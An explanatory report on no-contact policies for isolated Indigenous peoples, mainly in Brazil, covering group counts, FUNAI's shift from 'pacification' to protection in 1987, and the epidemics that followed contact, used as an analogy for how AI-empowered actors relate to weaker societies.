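# What the no-contact policy for uncontacted peoples suggests about powerful AI and weaker societies

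## Who are uncontacted peoples, and what does a no-contact policy involve?

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups that have no regular contact with the society around them and usually avoid it. About 95 per cent of the known groups live in the Amazon rainforest, most of them in Brazil. The others live in the dry forest of the Chaco in Bolivia and Paraguay, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Contact has often been fatal. According to Scientific American's *The Race to Save Colombia's Uncontacted Tribes from Outsiders*, many Amazonian villages lost between 50 and 90 per cent of their people after contact because they lacked immunity to diseases that outsiders carry.

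Some governments have responded with a no-contact policy. The state promises not to start contact, keeps other people off the group's land, and steps in only in an emergency or when the group seeks contact. Brazil adopted its rule of protecting from a distance in 1987, according to Rossini (2026) in *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*. Peru followed Brazil's model and made it national policy in 2006.

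Most of these groups are not literally uncontacted. According to Live Science's *Who are the least-contacted people on Earth?*, the term has no strict definition. A United Nations description covers any Indigenous people, or part of one, that is not in steady touch with the larger society and mostly avoids outsiders. Peru's officials use an acronym for peoples "in isolation and initial contact", according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, while officials in Bolivia and Ecuador use one for "voluntary isolation". Brazilians mostly say *isolados* (isolated people). This report uses "isolated" and "uncontacted" interchangeably. Recently contacted peoples are groups whose regular contact began only recently and who are still highly vulnerable to disease and loss of land.

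Most isolated groups know that outsiders exist, and some know a good deal about them. The fullest account, *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, describes some groups that occasionally meet neighbouring Indigenous people, some that raid nearby villages, and some that shout warnings from a distance. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil appear to deal regularly with other isolated groups. Most isolated groups have metal tools, which they get by trading with other tribes, taking them from settlements, or picking up what people abandon and what washes ashore.

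Neighbouring peoples can also endanger isolated groups. Marcelo dos Santos, then an official at FUNAI, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous peoples, described one case in *Prime Directive for the Last Americans*, a Scientific American profile from about 2007. He said that Indigenous people in Ecuador who were already in contact with the wider society had killed 20 isolated people the year before.

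Many isolated groups probably descend from fugitives. During the Amazon rubber boom, which the anthropologist Glenn Shepard dates to 1895–1912, rubber barons enslaved Amazonian peoples to tap the trees and killed large numbers of them. Shepard says in *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) that some groups fled then and have avoided all other peoples since.

The Yuri and Passé of Colombia began fleeing white slavers even earlier, and scholars thought they had died out. In the late 1960s, a rubber and fur trader named Julian Gil followed a worn path to a longhouse full of people celebrating. The meeting turned violent. Gil disappeared, several of the group died, and Colombian soldiers took prisoners, whom they freed after an international outcry. In 2010 the environmentalist Roberto Franco flew over the area in a Cessna and photographed a longhouse and a painted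 woman looking up at the plane. Scientific American reported estimates of the group's size ranging from 50 to 500.

Nobody can ask isolated people about their ancestors, so these histories rest on old records, where the groups live and what neighbours remember. This evidence still casts doubt on the idea, in Scientific American's profile, of people living "exactly as they have since prehistoric times". For many groups, isolation is partly a response to what outsiders did to them.

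### How many groups are there?

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in 10 countries. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. Venezuela, Ecuador and Paraguay have eight between them, and Asia and the Pacific have another eight. (The national figures add up to slightly more than 196, presumably because some peoples move across borders.) Unconfirmed reports from places such as Suriname, French Guiana and Malaysia would raise the total to as many as 225. Most groups are small. The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, number about 750, and around 500 of the Hongana Manyawa of Indonesia live without contact. The Akuntsu of Brazil, who survived attacks by ranchers' gunmen, numbered seven when they were contacted in 1995, and three are alive today.

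FUNAI's numbers are lower. Oliveira reported on 5 December 2026 that the agency holds 115 records of isolated peoples in Brazil, of which it has confirmed 29 and is still studying 86. Across South America, too, most records lack official recognition. Mongabay's *Methods to recognize the Amazon's isolated peoples* (2025) cites 188 records, from a report by an international working group on isolated peoples, and says that states officially recognise only 60. Survival also gives a figure of 188 for South America, so the two counts may well share much of their evidence and should not be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

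The differences come mainly from the standard of proof. Survival includes a group when it judges the evidence credible, while FUNAI sends expeditions, sometimes over many years, before it moves a record from "under study" to "confirmed". The news outlet Brasil de Fato reported that specialised FUNAI teams had confirmed five of more than 80 records since 2010. Fieldwork does not always settle the matter. Months after a FUNAI expedition confirmed a group near Lábrea, in the south of Amazonas state, the agency's leadership had still not recognised the finding. FUNAI planned to cut the number of unchecked records from 86 to 82 in 2025, and its *Relatório de Gestão Integrado 2025* (2026) marks the target as met, but the count of December 2026 has 86 records under study.

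Counts of uncontacted peoples affect how land can be used, because an official finding that people live in a forest can close it to business. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, said that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the isolated Amazonian native. According to Survival International, officials under Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro conspired to suppress evidence of isolated people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could move in. Survival is itself a campaigning organisation, and it withholds precise locations to protect the groups, which also prevents others from checking its list entry by entry. Its total has grown from "at least 70" in 2000 to 196, mainly because neighbours, Indigenous organisations and some governments have documented more groups, and because loggers and miners have forced more of them into the open.

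The figure of 196 is best read as an estimate of how many groups probably exist, and FUNAI's 29 as the number whose existence the Brazilian state accepts as proven. Neither figure measures population. The lower figure may matter more to the groups themselves, since protection tends to follow official recognition.

### The parts of a no-contact policy

A government must know where a group is in order to leave it alone, so it first searches for the group without making contact. FUNAI's teams combine Indigenous and scientific knowledge to interpret clues in the forest, such as footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens, hunting trails, traps and marks on trees. *Arqueologia do presente* (Lobato, 2026) calls this method an archaeology of the present. The teams also use satellite images and overflights, and Indigenous neighbours are often the first to report a group's presence. In 1998, such evidence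 was enough for Brazil to fully recognise the Massaco territory for an isolated people whom no outsider had yet seen.

The next step is to recognize the group's land. In Brazil, full recognition is called demarcation, which ends with the president's signature and can take decades. Workers finished marking out the territory of the isolated Kawahiva, in Mato Grosso state, only in 2026, more than 27 years after Brazil had confirmed that the group existed. That August, Levi (2026) reported in *Demarcação física da Terra Indígena Kawahiva do Rio Pardo (MT) é finalizada* that the president had still not signed.

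During such delays, FUNAI can issue a land-use restriction order, which closes an area while the longer procedure runs. In January 2025 it closed about 538,000 hectares for isolated Mashco people on the Chandless river until demarcation is complete. Legal protection is still incomplete. Oliveira cites a study that places Brazil's records of isolated peoples in 86 territories: 54 Indigenous lands, 24 conservation areas and eight places with no legal protection. Survival estimates that 36 of the country's 124 groups live on land without any status as Indigenous territory. A nature reserve may keep ranchers out, but its purpose is to protect the forest, and the people in it have no recognised claim to the land.

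Legal status does little unless someone guards the boundary. Brazil gives that job to protection fronts, state teams that monitor and guard the land of isolated people without approaching them. Their crews take turns at forest bases so that someone is always present, and they control who enters. FUNAI lists rebuilding its workforce, especially its field teams, among its main difficulties. Indigenous neighbours fill part of the gap. In the Arariboia territory in Maranhão, in north-eastern Brazil, Guajajara volunteers patrol a forest that their people share with isolated Awá. They have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they began, and loggers and other invaders have killed six of the volunteers. In Colombia, communities of the Curare reserve have run their own patrols and control posts since 2012 to protect the group that Franco photographed.

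The ban on entry also applies to people who want to help. FUNAI runs no aid projects among isolated groups, and it told Oliveira that it aims to secure the conditions for them to stay in isolation "if that is the group's decision". Medical work therefore takes place around the group. Health barriers at the access points are meant to keep infections out, and contingency plans set out what staff should do if isolated people appear.

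Staff needed such a plan on 16 November 2026, when about 20 isolated Awá walked up to a FUNAI post near Tawari, a Guajajara village in Arariboia. Oropeza's *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026) reports that villagers offered them yams. The Awá took the food and went back into the forest. The gift was kindly meant, but it also risked infecting them. Two days later, Servindi's *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (2026) reported that the federal government had set up a situation room and sent health and monitoring teams. A no-contact policy binds outsiders but leaves isolated groups free to approach, so outsiders must be ready to treat people they have never met, at a time those people choose.

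### The question behind the policy

The villagers at Tawari wished the Awá well, as did many of the officials and doctors who took part in earlier contacts, but good intentions gave no protection against influenza. The stronger side also could not ask permission first, because asking would itself have been contact. What does a far stronger party owe a weaker one that it can harm without meaning to? Should it stay away, or offer help and accept the risks of helping? And who decides, when the weaker party cannot know in advance what it would be agreeing to?

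Advanced artificial intelligence raises the same questions. An AI-empowered actor is a government, company or other group whose power over others rests largely on advanced AI. By late 2026 leading AI systems can carry out long software projects with little supervision, find security flaws in computer networks and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. The most capable systems come from a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they run on. A village, a small language community or a poor state may have no say in how these companies use their systems but still have to live with the results.

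The comparison with AI has limits. Software does not spread disease, and most communities already have some contact with the companies that make it. But the Indigenous cases provide a long record, which arguments about AI mostly lack, of what happened when a much stronger society reached a weaker one, including when it meant to help.

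## Why did Brazil stop seeking contact in 1987?

Brazil stopped seeking contact because the officials who made the contacts concluded that they were killing the people they meant to protect. For most of the twentieth century, the state had sent teams into the forest to find isolated groups, win their trust and persuade them to settle. Many of the men on these teams believed they were saving lives, and there was some truth in this, given what others on the frontier were doing. *Uma análise sobre o colapso da política de não contato* (Lenarducci, 2020) quotes the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro describing how settlers in the interior shot Indigenous people, poisoned them with strychnine and deliberately infected them with smallpox.

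### The doctrine of "pacification"

In 1910 the government created the Indian Protection Service under Cândido Rondon, an army officer who was building telegraph lines through the interior. Rondon forbade his men to shoot back. Once, near a Nambikwara village, an arrow hit his bandolier and his officers wanted to retaliate. He refused, saying that he and his men were the invaders. Sydney Possuelo, who led the 1987 reform, told Mongabay this story in 2023. He had adopted Rondon's motto, "die if necessary, never kill", for his own expeditions.

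Rondon still meant to change the way these people lived. As a positivist, he believed that societies advance through fixed stages, and he saw Indigenous life as an early stage on the way to Brazilian citizenship. According to *Una política «a medio camino»* (Jabur, 2021), he prescribed a cycle in which a group would settle in one place, come to depend on machetes, axes and clothing, and then work to get more of them. The civil code of 1916 put Indigenous people under state guardianship and limited their civil rights in much the same way as those of Brazilians aged 16 to 21.

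The service closed in disgrace in 1967, the year an official inquiry, the Figueiredo report, documented the extermination of whole groups, poisonings and torture. The government replaced the service with FUNAI, which kept many of the same staff and the same aim. The Indian Statute of 1973 committed the state to preserving Indigenous cultures and, in the same sentence, to integrating Indigenous people "progressively and harmoniously" into the nation.

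### How an attraction front worked

FUNAI carried out this policy through attraction fronts, teams that drew isolated groups into contact, often to clear land for roads or dams. *The Brazilian Indian Minority* (Junqueira, 1984) describes the method from the first gift to the final settlement.

A front usually began when a business or a public project wanted land where isolated people lived. FUNAI sent ten to fifteen agents, a number chosen mainly for their safety. They left axes, knives, scissors and aluminium pots where the group would find them, and waited. The group might ignore or threaten the agents for some time, but in most cases it eventually came out to meet them peacefully. Junqueira thought people came because the gifts suggested a safe alliance that would free them from attacks. FUNAI then usually closed off a tract of land within the group's supposed territory.

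The first agents then handed over to a station head, who gradually stopped giving things away. He traded goods for handicrafts and meals for chores. He lent out shotguns and took a share of the game. Hunters who got their own guns still had to come to him for ammunition. The station also provided the only medical care. Once the group depended on all this, staff discouraged or forbade it from moving around the forest. FUNAI then withdrew all but three or four of its agents and started farming projects that relied on Indigenous labour. It also appointed or endorsed leaders who suited the administration.

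Outsiders could now use the rest of the land, or sometimes all of it. Jabur writes that in the 1970s and 1980s the fronts routinely removed peoples from their territories to make way for construction. Francisco Meirelles, one of the best-known contact specialists, said he saw no alternative to letting rubber companies pay for "pacification" and moving the groups away from areas of economic interest.

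At each step the group accepted something it wanted. But the people who took axes from a trail were not agreeing to a road or a move to a reserve, and they had no way of knowing that these would follow.

### The road building of the 1970s

In 1970 Brazil's military government announced a programme to settle the Amazon along two new highways, the Trans-Amazonian and the road from Cuiabá to Santarém. Before work began, it asked FUNAI to urgently make contact with any Indigenous people along the routes. FUNAI knew of twelve isolated groups there. According to Jabur, the machines would arrive whether or not a contact team had finished, and superiors pressed the teams for dates but left them short of staff and supplies. Medical care after contact barely existed. One official view at the time was that it was "normal" for half of a newly contacted group to die.

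The Parakanã went through this more than once. They numbered about 1,000 when a railway crossed their land around 1900, and over the next fifty years they lost a quarter of their people to infectious disease. They retreated into the forest, but FUNAI contacted them again when the Trans-Amazonian Highway reached them, and moved them to a reserve. The state then began building a dam that would flood much of the reserve. The streams near their next site had no fish, and peasants were already moving onto the land. By 1982, Junqueira reports, about half of those who had accepted contact with FUNAI were gone, and little more than 170 remained.

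In October 1986, 23 people met to discuss such cases. Two missionary and Indigenous-support organisations, CIMI and OPAN, had called the meeting, and anthropologists, lawyers, Indigenous representatives and FUNAI staff took part. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups* reproduces the figures in their communiqué:

| People | Earlier population | Later population | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
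| Panará, contacted in 1973 for the BR-163 highway | 400 | 87 | 78% |
| Waimiri Atroari, contacted during work on the BR-174 highway | about 3,000 | 500 | 83% |
| Cinta-Larga | about 5,000 in the 1960s | at most 1,000 in 1986 | at least 80% |

The later figures are more reliable, especially for the Panará, whose 87 survivors the state moved to the Xingu Indigenous Park. The earlier figures are estimates, because nobody had been able to count these peoples, and the meeting's participants were campaigning against further contacts. Even if each people had been only half as large as the communiqué stated, each would still have lost more than half its population. The declines are also within the range of 50 to 90 per cent already mentioned. Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015) gives the same range, though that range may rest partly on the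 same cases. The figures do not separate losses from disease from those caused by violence, hunger and flight.

The communiqué also named the Tapayuna, whom the state had moved from the Arinos river to the Xingu after disease had killed many of them. *Justiça ordena demarcação de território indígena Tapayuna no MT* (Barros, 2026) reports that, about forty years after the communiqué, a judge gave the government 24 months to demarcate their land and ordered it and FUNAI to pay 10 million reais and apologise publicly. Higher courts could still overturn the ruling.

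The participants in 1986 were more urgently worried about a special plan FUNAI was announcing to attract the last isolated groups. They suspected it was meant to clear the way for the next round of development projects. They drew up a map of isolated groups and circulated their conclusions among Indigenous-support organisations.

### The contact specialists change their minds

The decisive criticism came eight months later, from inside FUNAI. The agency's field specialists in making contact were called *sertanistas*, after the *sertão*, the undeveloped interior. Possuelo was one of the most experienced and had met seven groups as they came out of the forest for the first time. In *Uncontacted tribes*, he recalls a 1971 expedition on which he found sharpened bamboo stakes that a group had hidden under leaves to keep visitors away. He carried on with the work. He writes that he sincerely believed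 at the time that he was inviting people to share a more technologically advanced world.

The expedition to the Arara, who lived near the new Trans-Amazonian Highway in Pará, changed Possuelo's mind. FUNAI had been trying to approach them for nine years when, in December 1979, arrows seriously injured several of its workers and it sent for him. He asked for medical staff, a helicopter and the removal of invaders from the area. Nine months later some of the Arara came to the post. Some stayed, and the others went back to their longhouse. When a few of those at the post began to cough, the team gave them antibiotics at once, but it could not treat those who had left. Search parties found a number of them dead in the forest. One was a woman whose daughter, aged five or six, was lying on top of her and trying to nurse.

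The Arara case made it harder to blame the earlier deaths on a lack of doctors and transport. Possuelo had obtained both, unlike other fronts, and people still died because those who went home carried the illness with them. However, he was recalling these events more than forty years later, and one expedition cannot show that every planned contact must fail. Specialists still disagree on that question.

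In June 1987 he brought FUNAI's specialists together for the First Meeting of Sertanistas. They sent thirteen conclusions to the agency's president, Romero Jucá. The main one was that contact harms Indigenous people, so the state should attempt it only when a group's survival is at risk. In the meeting's document, which Lenarducci quotes at length, the specialists called themselves "spearheads of a complex, cold and determined society". They wrote that they were entering inhabited land without invitation or consent, creating needs that the people there had never had, and often leading them to their deaths.

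The sertanistas also changed their view of peaceful contact, which the old doctrine had treated as a success. They concluded that groups sought or allowed contact because their societies were already in danger and they saw no other way out.

One colleague complained that the change would take away the glory of revealing unknown peoples to the world. Possuelo answered that a sertanista's glory should lie in "defending a people he will never see".

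The sertanistas' testimony carries particular weight because they had seen the deaths themselves and were condemning their own life's work. But they also stood to gain from the reform. Sertanistas were dying on these expeditions too, and the reform gave them a formal career and a new department, headed by Possuelo. Nearly all their experience came from groups whose land the state was taking at the same time, so it could not show how contact would have gone without that pressure.

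### From attraction to protection

FUNAI turned the conclusions into rules in 1987 and 1988. A new unit for isolated peoples had three tasks. It first had to locate each group. Staff at surveillance posts and in mobile teams then had to stay close enough to notice invaders but far enough away to avoid meeting the group. The third task was contact, which was allowed only when people faced death. Before making contact, staff had to draw up a health plan. They also had to send people and supplies quickly and help with food.

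Protection fronts, six at first and later twelve, replaced the attraction fronts. The new teams used many of the old tracking skills, but to keep away from people. The plan also became a model for other countries, including Peru.

The exception for groups at risk left much to judgement. The 1988 ordinance sets out the dangers of both invasion and contact, but Lenarducci finds it unclear about how to choose between them. According to the Pulitzer Center, FUNAI still contacted five groups between 1987 and 2013. Jabur's list also has five peoples, if each is counted once: the Arara, Awá, Akuntsu, Kanoê and Korubo.

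Possuelo himself organised contact with the Korubo in 1996, when his team met a group of about 18 people in the Javari Valley, near the border with Peru. According to FUNAI's reports, Korubo had killed 22 non-Indigenous people between 1965 and 1989, and there are accounts of at least six massacres of Korubo in the same period. Lenarducci considers the contact justified because of the many conflicts and deaths the group later described to the team. He also notes that FUNAI acted partly out of fear of attacks on its own new base.

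Care after contact was also uneven. Specialised teams helped the Korubo, Akuntsu and Kanoê. The Awá and some of the Arara and Yanomami lost their specialised teams, and ordinary regional offices took over their care without common guidelines until FUNAI set up new protection fronts for these peoples.

### How far does the policy depend on who governs?

The rule's wording has lasted. Jabur cites a 2017 regulation that requires FUNAI to guarantee isolated peoples their freedom without any obligation to contact them. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto 11226* (2022) kept that principle. It dates from October 2022, in the last months of Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, and was FUNAI's statute until August 2025. On 5 December 2026 the agency again told Oliveira that it does not force contact.

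The policy survived a more direct test at the start of 2006, when FUNAI's president, Mércio Pereira Gomes, dismissed Possuelo, who had run the unit for nearly two decades with few interruptions. Possuelo's replacement, Marcelo dos Santos, was another of the agency's contact specialists.

A sharper break came in February 2020, when FUNAI, under Bolsonaro, put Ricardo Lopes Dias in charge of the unit. He was an anthropologist who had worked as a missionary for the New Tribes Mission, an evangelical organisation that seeks to convert remote peoples. Federal prosecutors challenged the appointment in court. An appeals court suspended him in May, a higher court reinstated him in June, and FUNAI removed him in November. The no-contact rule stayed in force throughout, but it allows contact when a group is judged to be in enough danger. A head of unit who favours contact could use that exception to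 bring it about.

Protecting land depends even more on the president, whose signature completes each demarcation. Ratifications began to decline well before Bolsonaro, under a president of the left. Fernando Henrique Cardoso ratified 118 Indigenous lands in eight years, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ratified 81 in his first eight. Dilma Rousseff, from Lula's party, had ratified only 11 by mid-2015. These figures cover all Indigenous peoples, not only isolated ones. Rousseff's government spokesman said that demarcations naturally fall as the demand is met. But Antenor Vaz, who had written FUNAI's procedures for isolated peoples, told the Pulitzer Center that the government saw Indigenous people as an obstacle to farming and mining.

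Lula returned to office in 2023. Funai and the Ministério dos Povos Indígenas (2026), in *Íntegra da resposta da Funai e do Ministério dos Povos Indígenas*, say that he restarted demarcation "after years" of standstill and that the state has removed invaders from 12 Indigenous lands. Harari and Barros (2026), in *Lula 4*, report that by late November 2026 he had ratified 20 lands and another 74 needed only his signature.

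Even ratification may not give people the use of their land. Brazil ratified Cachoeira Seca, home to one group of the Arara, in 2016. Jornal de Brasília's *STF cobra retirada de invasores de terra indígena* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-Indigenous families still live there illegally. The Supreme Court is pressing for their removal, but FUNAI says it lacks the money to compensate the families. Court cases can also slow a government that is willing to act. According to the Instituto Socioambiental, groups linked to agribusiness delayed the demarcation of the Kawahiva's land with repeated lawsuits.

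FUNAI has been short of money and staff under governments of every kind. In 2014 the government approved 2.77 million reais (about $1.15 million) for finding and protecting isolated groups, a fifth of what FUNAI had requested. The agency had 15 of the 30 frontier posts it said it needed, and two of the 14 specialised field teams. In a staffing note, FUNAI (2023) counted 2,306 workers, 1,343 of them permanent. The agency won approval for 502 new positions, but in a letter FUNAI (2023) warned that about 500 employees were due to retire, which would leave the size of its workforce roughly unchanged.

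Gonçalves (2025), in *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*, reported that 12 field teams were at work in December 2025. That number probably covers the protection fronts as a whole, so it does not show that the two specialised teams of 2014 had grown to 12. FUNAI was also hiring 1,000 temporary employees. Marco Aurélio Milken Tosta, who runs the unit for isolated peoples, acknowledged a "deficit" and named training, alongside money, as the biggest challenge, because staff need experience to read traces in the forest and the fitness to endure the expeditions. Temporary contracts are a poor solution to the training problem, because staff take their experience with them when they leave.

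The October 2026 election showed how quickly the policy's political circumstances could change. Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, by 51.78 to 48.22 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Conservatives did well in the Senate and in the Amazon states. Mongabay's *Brasil terá apenas três deputados federais indígenas em 2027* (2026) reports that only three Indigenous deputies will sit in the next lower house. In *Bancada indígena diminui no Congresso e lideranças se preparam para desmonte* (Celina, 2026), Indigenous leaders said they feared stalled demarcations and political control of FUNAI.

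Had Bolsonaro won, he might well have left the no-contact rule formally in place, as his father did as president. The greater danger would have been to the land recognitions, guards and budgets that keep outsiders away. Four days after the vote, Apib, the national alliance of Indigenous organisations, asked Lula to sign the recognition of 73 lands by the end of the year. A month later the lands still lacked his signature, and the list had grown to 74.

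## How many people died after contact, and why?

Nobody knows the total. Brazil has no systematic records of deaths after contact, according to *Better alone than in bad company*, an essay by Brazilian health workers who took part in several contacts. Even officials at the scene often lost count. During a measles epidemic among the Cinta-Larga in 1973, Jornal do Brasil's *Francisco Meireles diz que sarampo está matando índios cintas-largas em Rondônia* reported that the number of dead was unknown because people who felt the illness coming went into the forest and stayed there until they died.

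Records survive for only a scattering of outbreaks. For *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (2015), Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill searched the Instituto Socioambiental's online encyclopedia of Brazil's Indigenous peoples, along with older ethnographies, for any mention of epidemics, disease or contact. They found 117 epidemics, which struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people.

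The median outbreak killed 32 people in a population of 180, or 18 per cent. The worst killed 97 per cent and the mildest less than 1 per cent. These percentages are yearly death rates for the whole population, including people who never fell ill.

Outbreaks came in series, so an 18 per cent loss can be consistent with the losses of 50 to 90 per cent that other sources give for contact as a whole. Societies with more than one recorded outbreak had about seven years between them on average, and less soon after contact. Three outbreaks at the mean death rate of 25 per cent would leave 42 of every 100 people alive, if nobody was born in between. Violence and hunger added to the deaths.

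Measles accounted for 37 per cent of the records, influenza for 25 per cent and malaria for 13 per cent, though nobody had noted a disease for 27 of the outbreaks. The three diseases had similar mean death rates, between 24 and 28 per cent. The type of disease therefore explains little of the difference between peoples, whose losses ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody.

### How the death rate fell over time

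Time since contact explains somewhat more. Walker and colleagues fitted this curve to the 117 outbreaks:

death rate = 0.26e^(−0.036t)

Here t is the number of years since a society's first lasting peaceful contact with outsiders, and e is a constant, about 2.718. At contact, t is zero, the exponential term is 1, and the death rate is 26 per cent. After ten years the term is e^(−0.36), or 0.70, so the death rate is 0.26 × 0.70, or 18 per cent.

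| Years since contact (t) | Value of e^(−0.036t) | Share of the population killed in a year with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1% |

The death rate halves about every 19 years. This rate covers only years with an outbreak. Outbreaks also became less frequent, so a person's overall risk of dying in an epidemic fell faster than the table suggests. The records run from 1 to 88 years after contact, so the first and last rows extend the curve slightly beyond the evidence.

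The curve accounts for only 19 per cent of the variation in death rates. The rest must come from differences between the outbreaks, such as how much food and medicine people had, or from errors in the records. The Kayapó of Brazil are the only people with enough recorded outbreaks, eleven, for a curve of their own. Their curve starts at a death rate of 77 per cent and halves in less than six years. It fits much better, but the outbreaks struck different Kayapó groups that had made contact at different times.

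Death rates also fell over the century, regardless of the time since contact. To separate the two effects, Walker and colleagues built a second model that included both the calendar year and the years since contact. For a contact in 1963, the average year of the epidemics in the sample, the model predicts a death rate of 24 per cent. The predicted rate falls by about 1.6 per cent of its value with each later year, reaching 10 per cent for a hypothetical contact in 2015.

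That prediction is weak evidence about any contact today. The most recent contact in the data was in 1987, so the model extends a trend across 28 years for which the data include no new contacts. Only four of the outbreaks happened after 2000. Each killed less than 5 per cent of the population, but two were hepatitis, which is seldom fatal, and all four struck peoples who had been in contact for at least 13 years.

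The sample also omits contacts that caused no epidemic, because they left nothing to record. This makes contact look deadlier than it was. Groups that died out before anyone wrote about them are missing too, which has the opposite effect. Walker and colleagues left out several missionary contacts that they believe killed many people, including one with the Zuruahã of Brazil in 1978, because the documentation was poor. Nobody can say which effect is larger. The downward trend is probably real, but the 10 per cent figure could be much too high or much too low.

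### How an infection became a catastrophe

In the early 1950s a light-skinned man brought machetes, axes, mosquito nets and clothes to an isolated village on the upper Curanja river in Peru. He stayed one night, went on upriver, and came back a couple of weeks later and left a necklace of fish bones as a gift. Soon the villagers had sore throats and burning fevers. Marcelino Pinedo Cecilio, who was a small child there, estimates in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Visitor Brings Doom to an Isolated Tribe* (2015) that 200 people died. The rest scattered and blamed the necklace, which they thought was poisoned.

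Cecilio was remembering his early childhood some sixty years later, so his number is rough. But he described a village with large gardens and good relations with its neighbours, and he mentioned no attack or loss of land. Two short visits by a man with gifts were apparently enough to cause the deaths.

The villagers were vulnerable partly because there were so few of them. Measles leaves its survivors immune for life, so the virus needs a steady supply of newborn children to infect. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared 19 towns in England and Wales and concluded that measles was constantly present only in cities of more than about 250,000 people. In a forest village it infects nearly everyone and then dies out. If it doesn't return for a lifetime, the survivors die and nobody left is immune. The next outbreak is then a virgin-soil epidemic, in which people of all ages fall ill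 at once because almost nobody has been exposed to the disease before. This can happen to a people more than once, and the infection can reach them through Indigenous neighbours without any outsider coming near.

Blood tests support this account. Two years after missionaries contacted the Zo'é, in the Brazilian state of Pará, a health team tested 34 adults. None had antibodies to measles, rubella, chickenpox or hepatitis A or B. Researchers who tested Panará survivors in 1980 found no antibodies to the influenza viruses that had circulated before 1967, when FUNAI began approaching the group.

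Where measles is common, most people catch it as children, and their parents are immune and can nurse them. In a virgin-soil epidemic, which strikes a population with no immunity, the parents are too sick to nurse their children. Wellington Gomes Figueiredo, one of FUNAI's contact specialists, walked for half a day to an Arara village during an influenza epidemic in 1981. A boy of about seven came to the door of the longhouse and faced the visitors with a bow and arrow. Inside, everyone except one woman, Kutê, was too weak to get up, and she and the boy were feeding the whole group.

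In such a village nobody can fetch water, harvest the gardens or hunt, so people who would have survived the infection may die of thirst or hunger. The peoples of the upper Xingu in Brazil had a measles epidemic in 1954, and according to Latin America Bureau's *the measles from the time of my grandfather*, they know that earlier medical help and, "above all, food" would have saved lives.

Fear made the epidemics worse, because people who fled after catching an infection carried it to other camps and put themselves out of reach of treatment, as happened among the Arara. The Panará fell ill with coughs, fevers and chest pains while running from FUNAI's team. But fleeing can work if people leave before they are infected, and some Indigenous families in Brazil hid in the forest from swine flu in 2009 and from Covid-19 in 2020.

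Outsiders sometimes increased the danger of disease by bringing people together. Around 1962 a rancher named Gilberto Fernández persuaded about 300 Hitnü, a hunting and gathering people in the Arauca region of Colombia, to leave their scattered forest settlements and live beside his ranch. He built them houses and a ball court, and the present chief still describes him as a good man. Measles arrived in 1964 and killed at least 100 of them. An infection that might have stopped after a few families in the old settlements could reach everyone in the new village. The survivors burned the village and went back to the forest. Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) reconstructed these events in *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)*, using notebooks that an ethnographer filled between 1975 and 1982 and conversations with older Hitnü in 2023 and 2024.

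The Hitnü explain the epidemic differently. In one account, it followed the death of Akír, a respected shaman whom a group of white men shot in his house before dawn. In another, settlers had given axes, pots and cloth to a man called Inacho, who caused the illness out of envy when others came for gifts of their own. Both accounts connect the deaths to what the settlers had done, though neither mentions a virus.

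The loss of land harmed people more slowly, through hunger. A group that has to move, or that misses a planting season because everyone is sick, has less food when the next infection comes. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, and a lack of vitamin A makes measles more deadly. Infection also reduces appetite while increasing the body's need for energy.

### Inherited weakness or circumstances?

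The historian Alfred Crosby, who gave the term "virgin soil" its modern form in 1976, did not use it to mean that Indigenous Americans were born less able to resist European diseases. He put more weight on hunger, social chaos and the lack of exposure in childhood. But many later writers reduced his argument to the statement that Indigenous people had "no immunity", and the term has often been used to suggest an inborn weakness.

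David Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, objects that this phrase conflates three possibilities. People might have lacked protective genes, lacked the antibodies that come from having had a disease, or had healthy immune systems that hunger, exhaustion and stress then weakened. The difference matters for judging responsibility. If genes were the cause, the deaths look like a biological accident that would have followed any contact between the two populations. If hunger and forced removal were the cause, many of the deaths resulted from decisions that people could have made differently.

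Some evidence suggests that genes contributed to the deaths. Indigenous Amazonians descend from a small founding population and have unusually little genetic variety, including in the genes that help the immune system recognise an infection. The virologist Francis Black argued that this helps the measles virus, which adapts to one person's defences as it multiplies and then does more harm in the next person if their defences are similar. Researchers have also found unusual immune responses to tuberculosis among the Yanomami, although the many parasites they carry could explain those responses.

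Black's own fieldwork, however, is evidence against a general immune weakness. In 1966 he and his colleagues gave a live measles vaccine to Tiriyó people on Brazil's border with Suriname and spent a week recording the temperatures and symptoms of 110 of them. At the time, scientists were unsure whether people with no history of measles could cope with even a weakened virus. *An Unusual and Fast Disappearing Opportunity* (Dent and Santos, 2017) recounts that the team found "no serious impediment to their immunization". Black later found that the Yanomami and other Amazonian peoples responded normally to vaccines against several other diseases.

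Europeans also died in large numbers when their circumstances were similar. Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox circulating, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 inhabitants in a year. This death rate of 36 per cent was twice that of the median Amazonian outbreak. Measles killed 40 per cent of the soldiers who caught it during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, although they came from a population that had lived with the disease for centuries.

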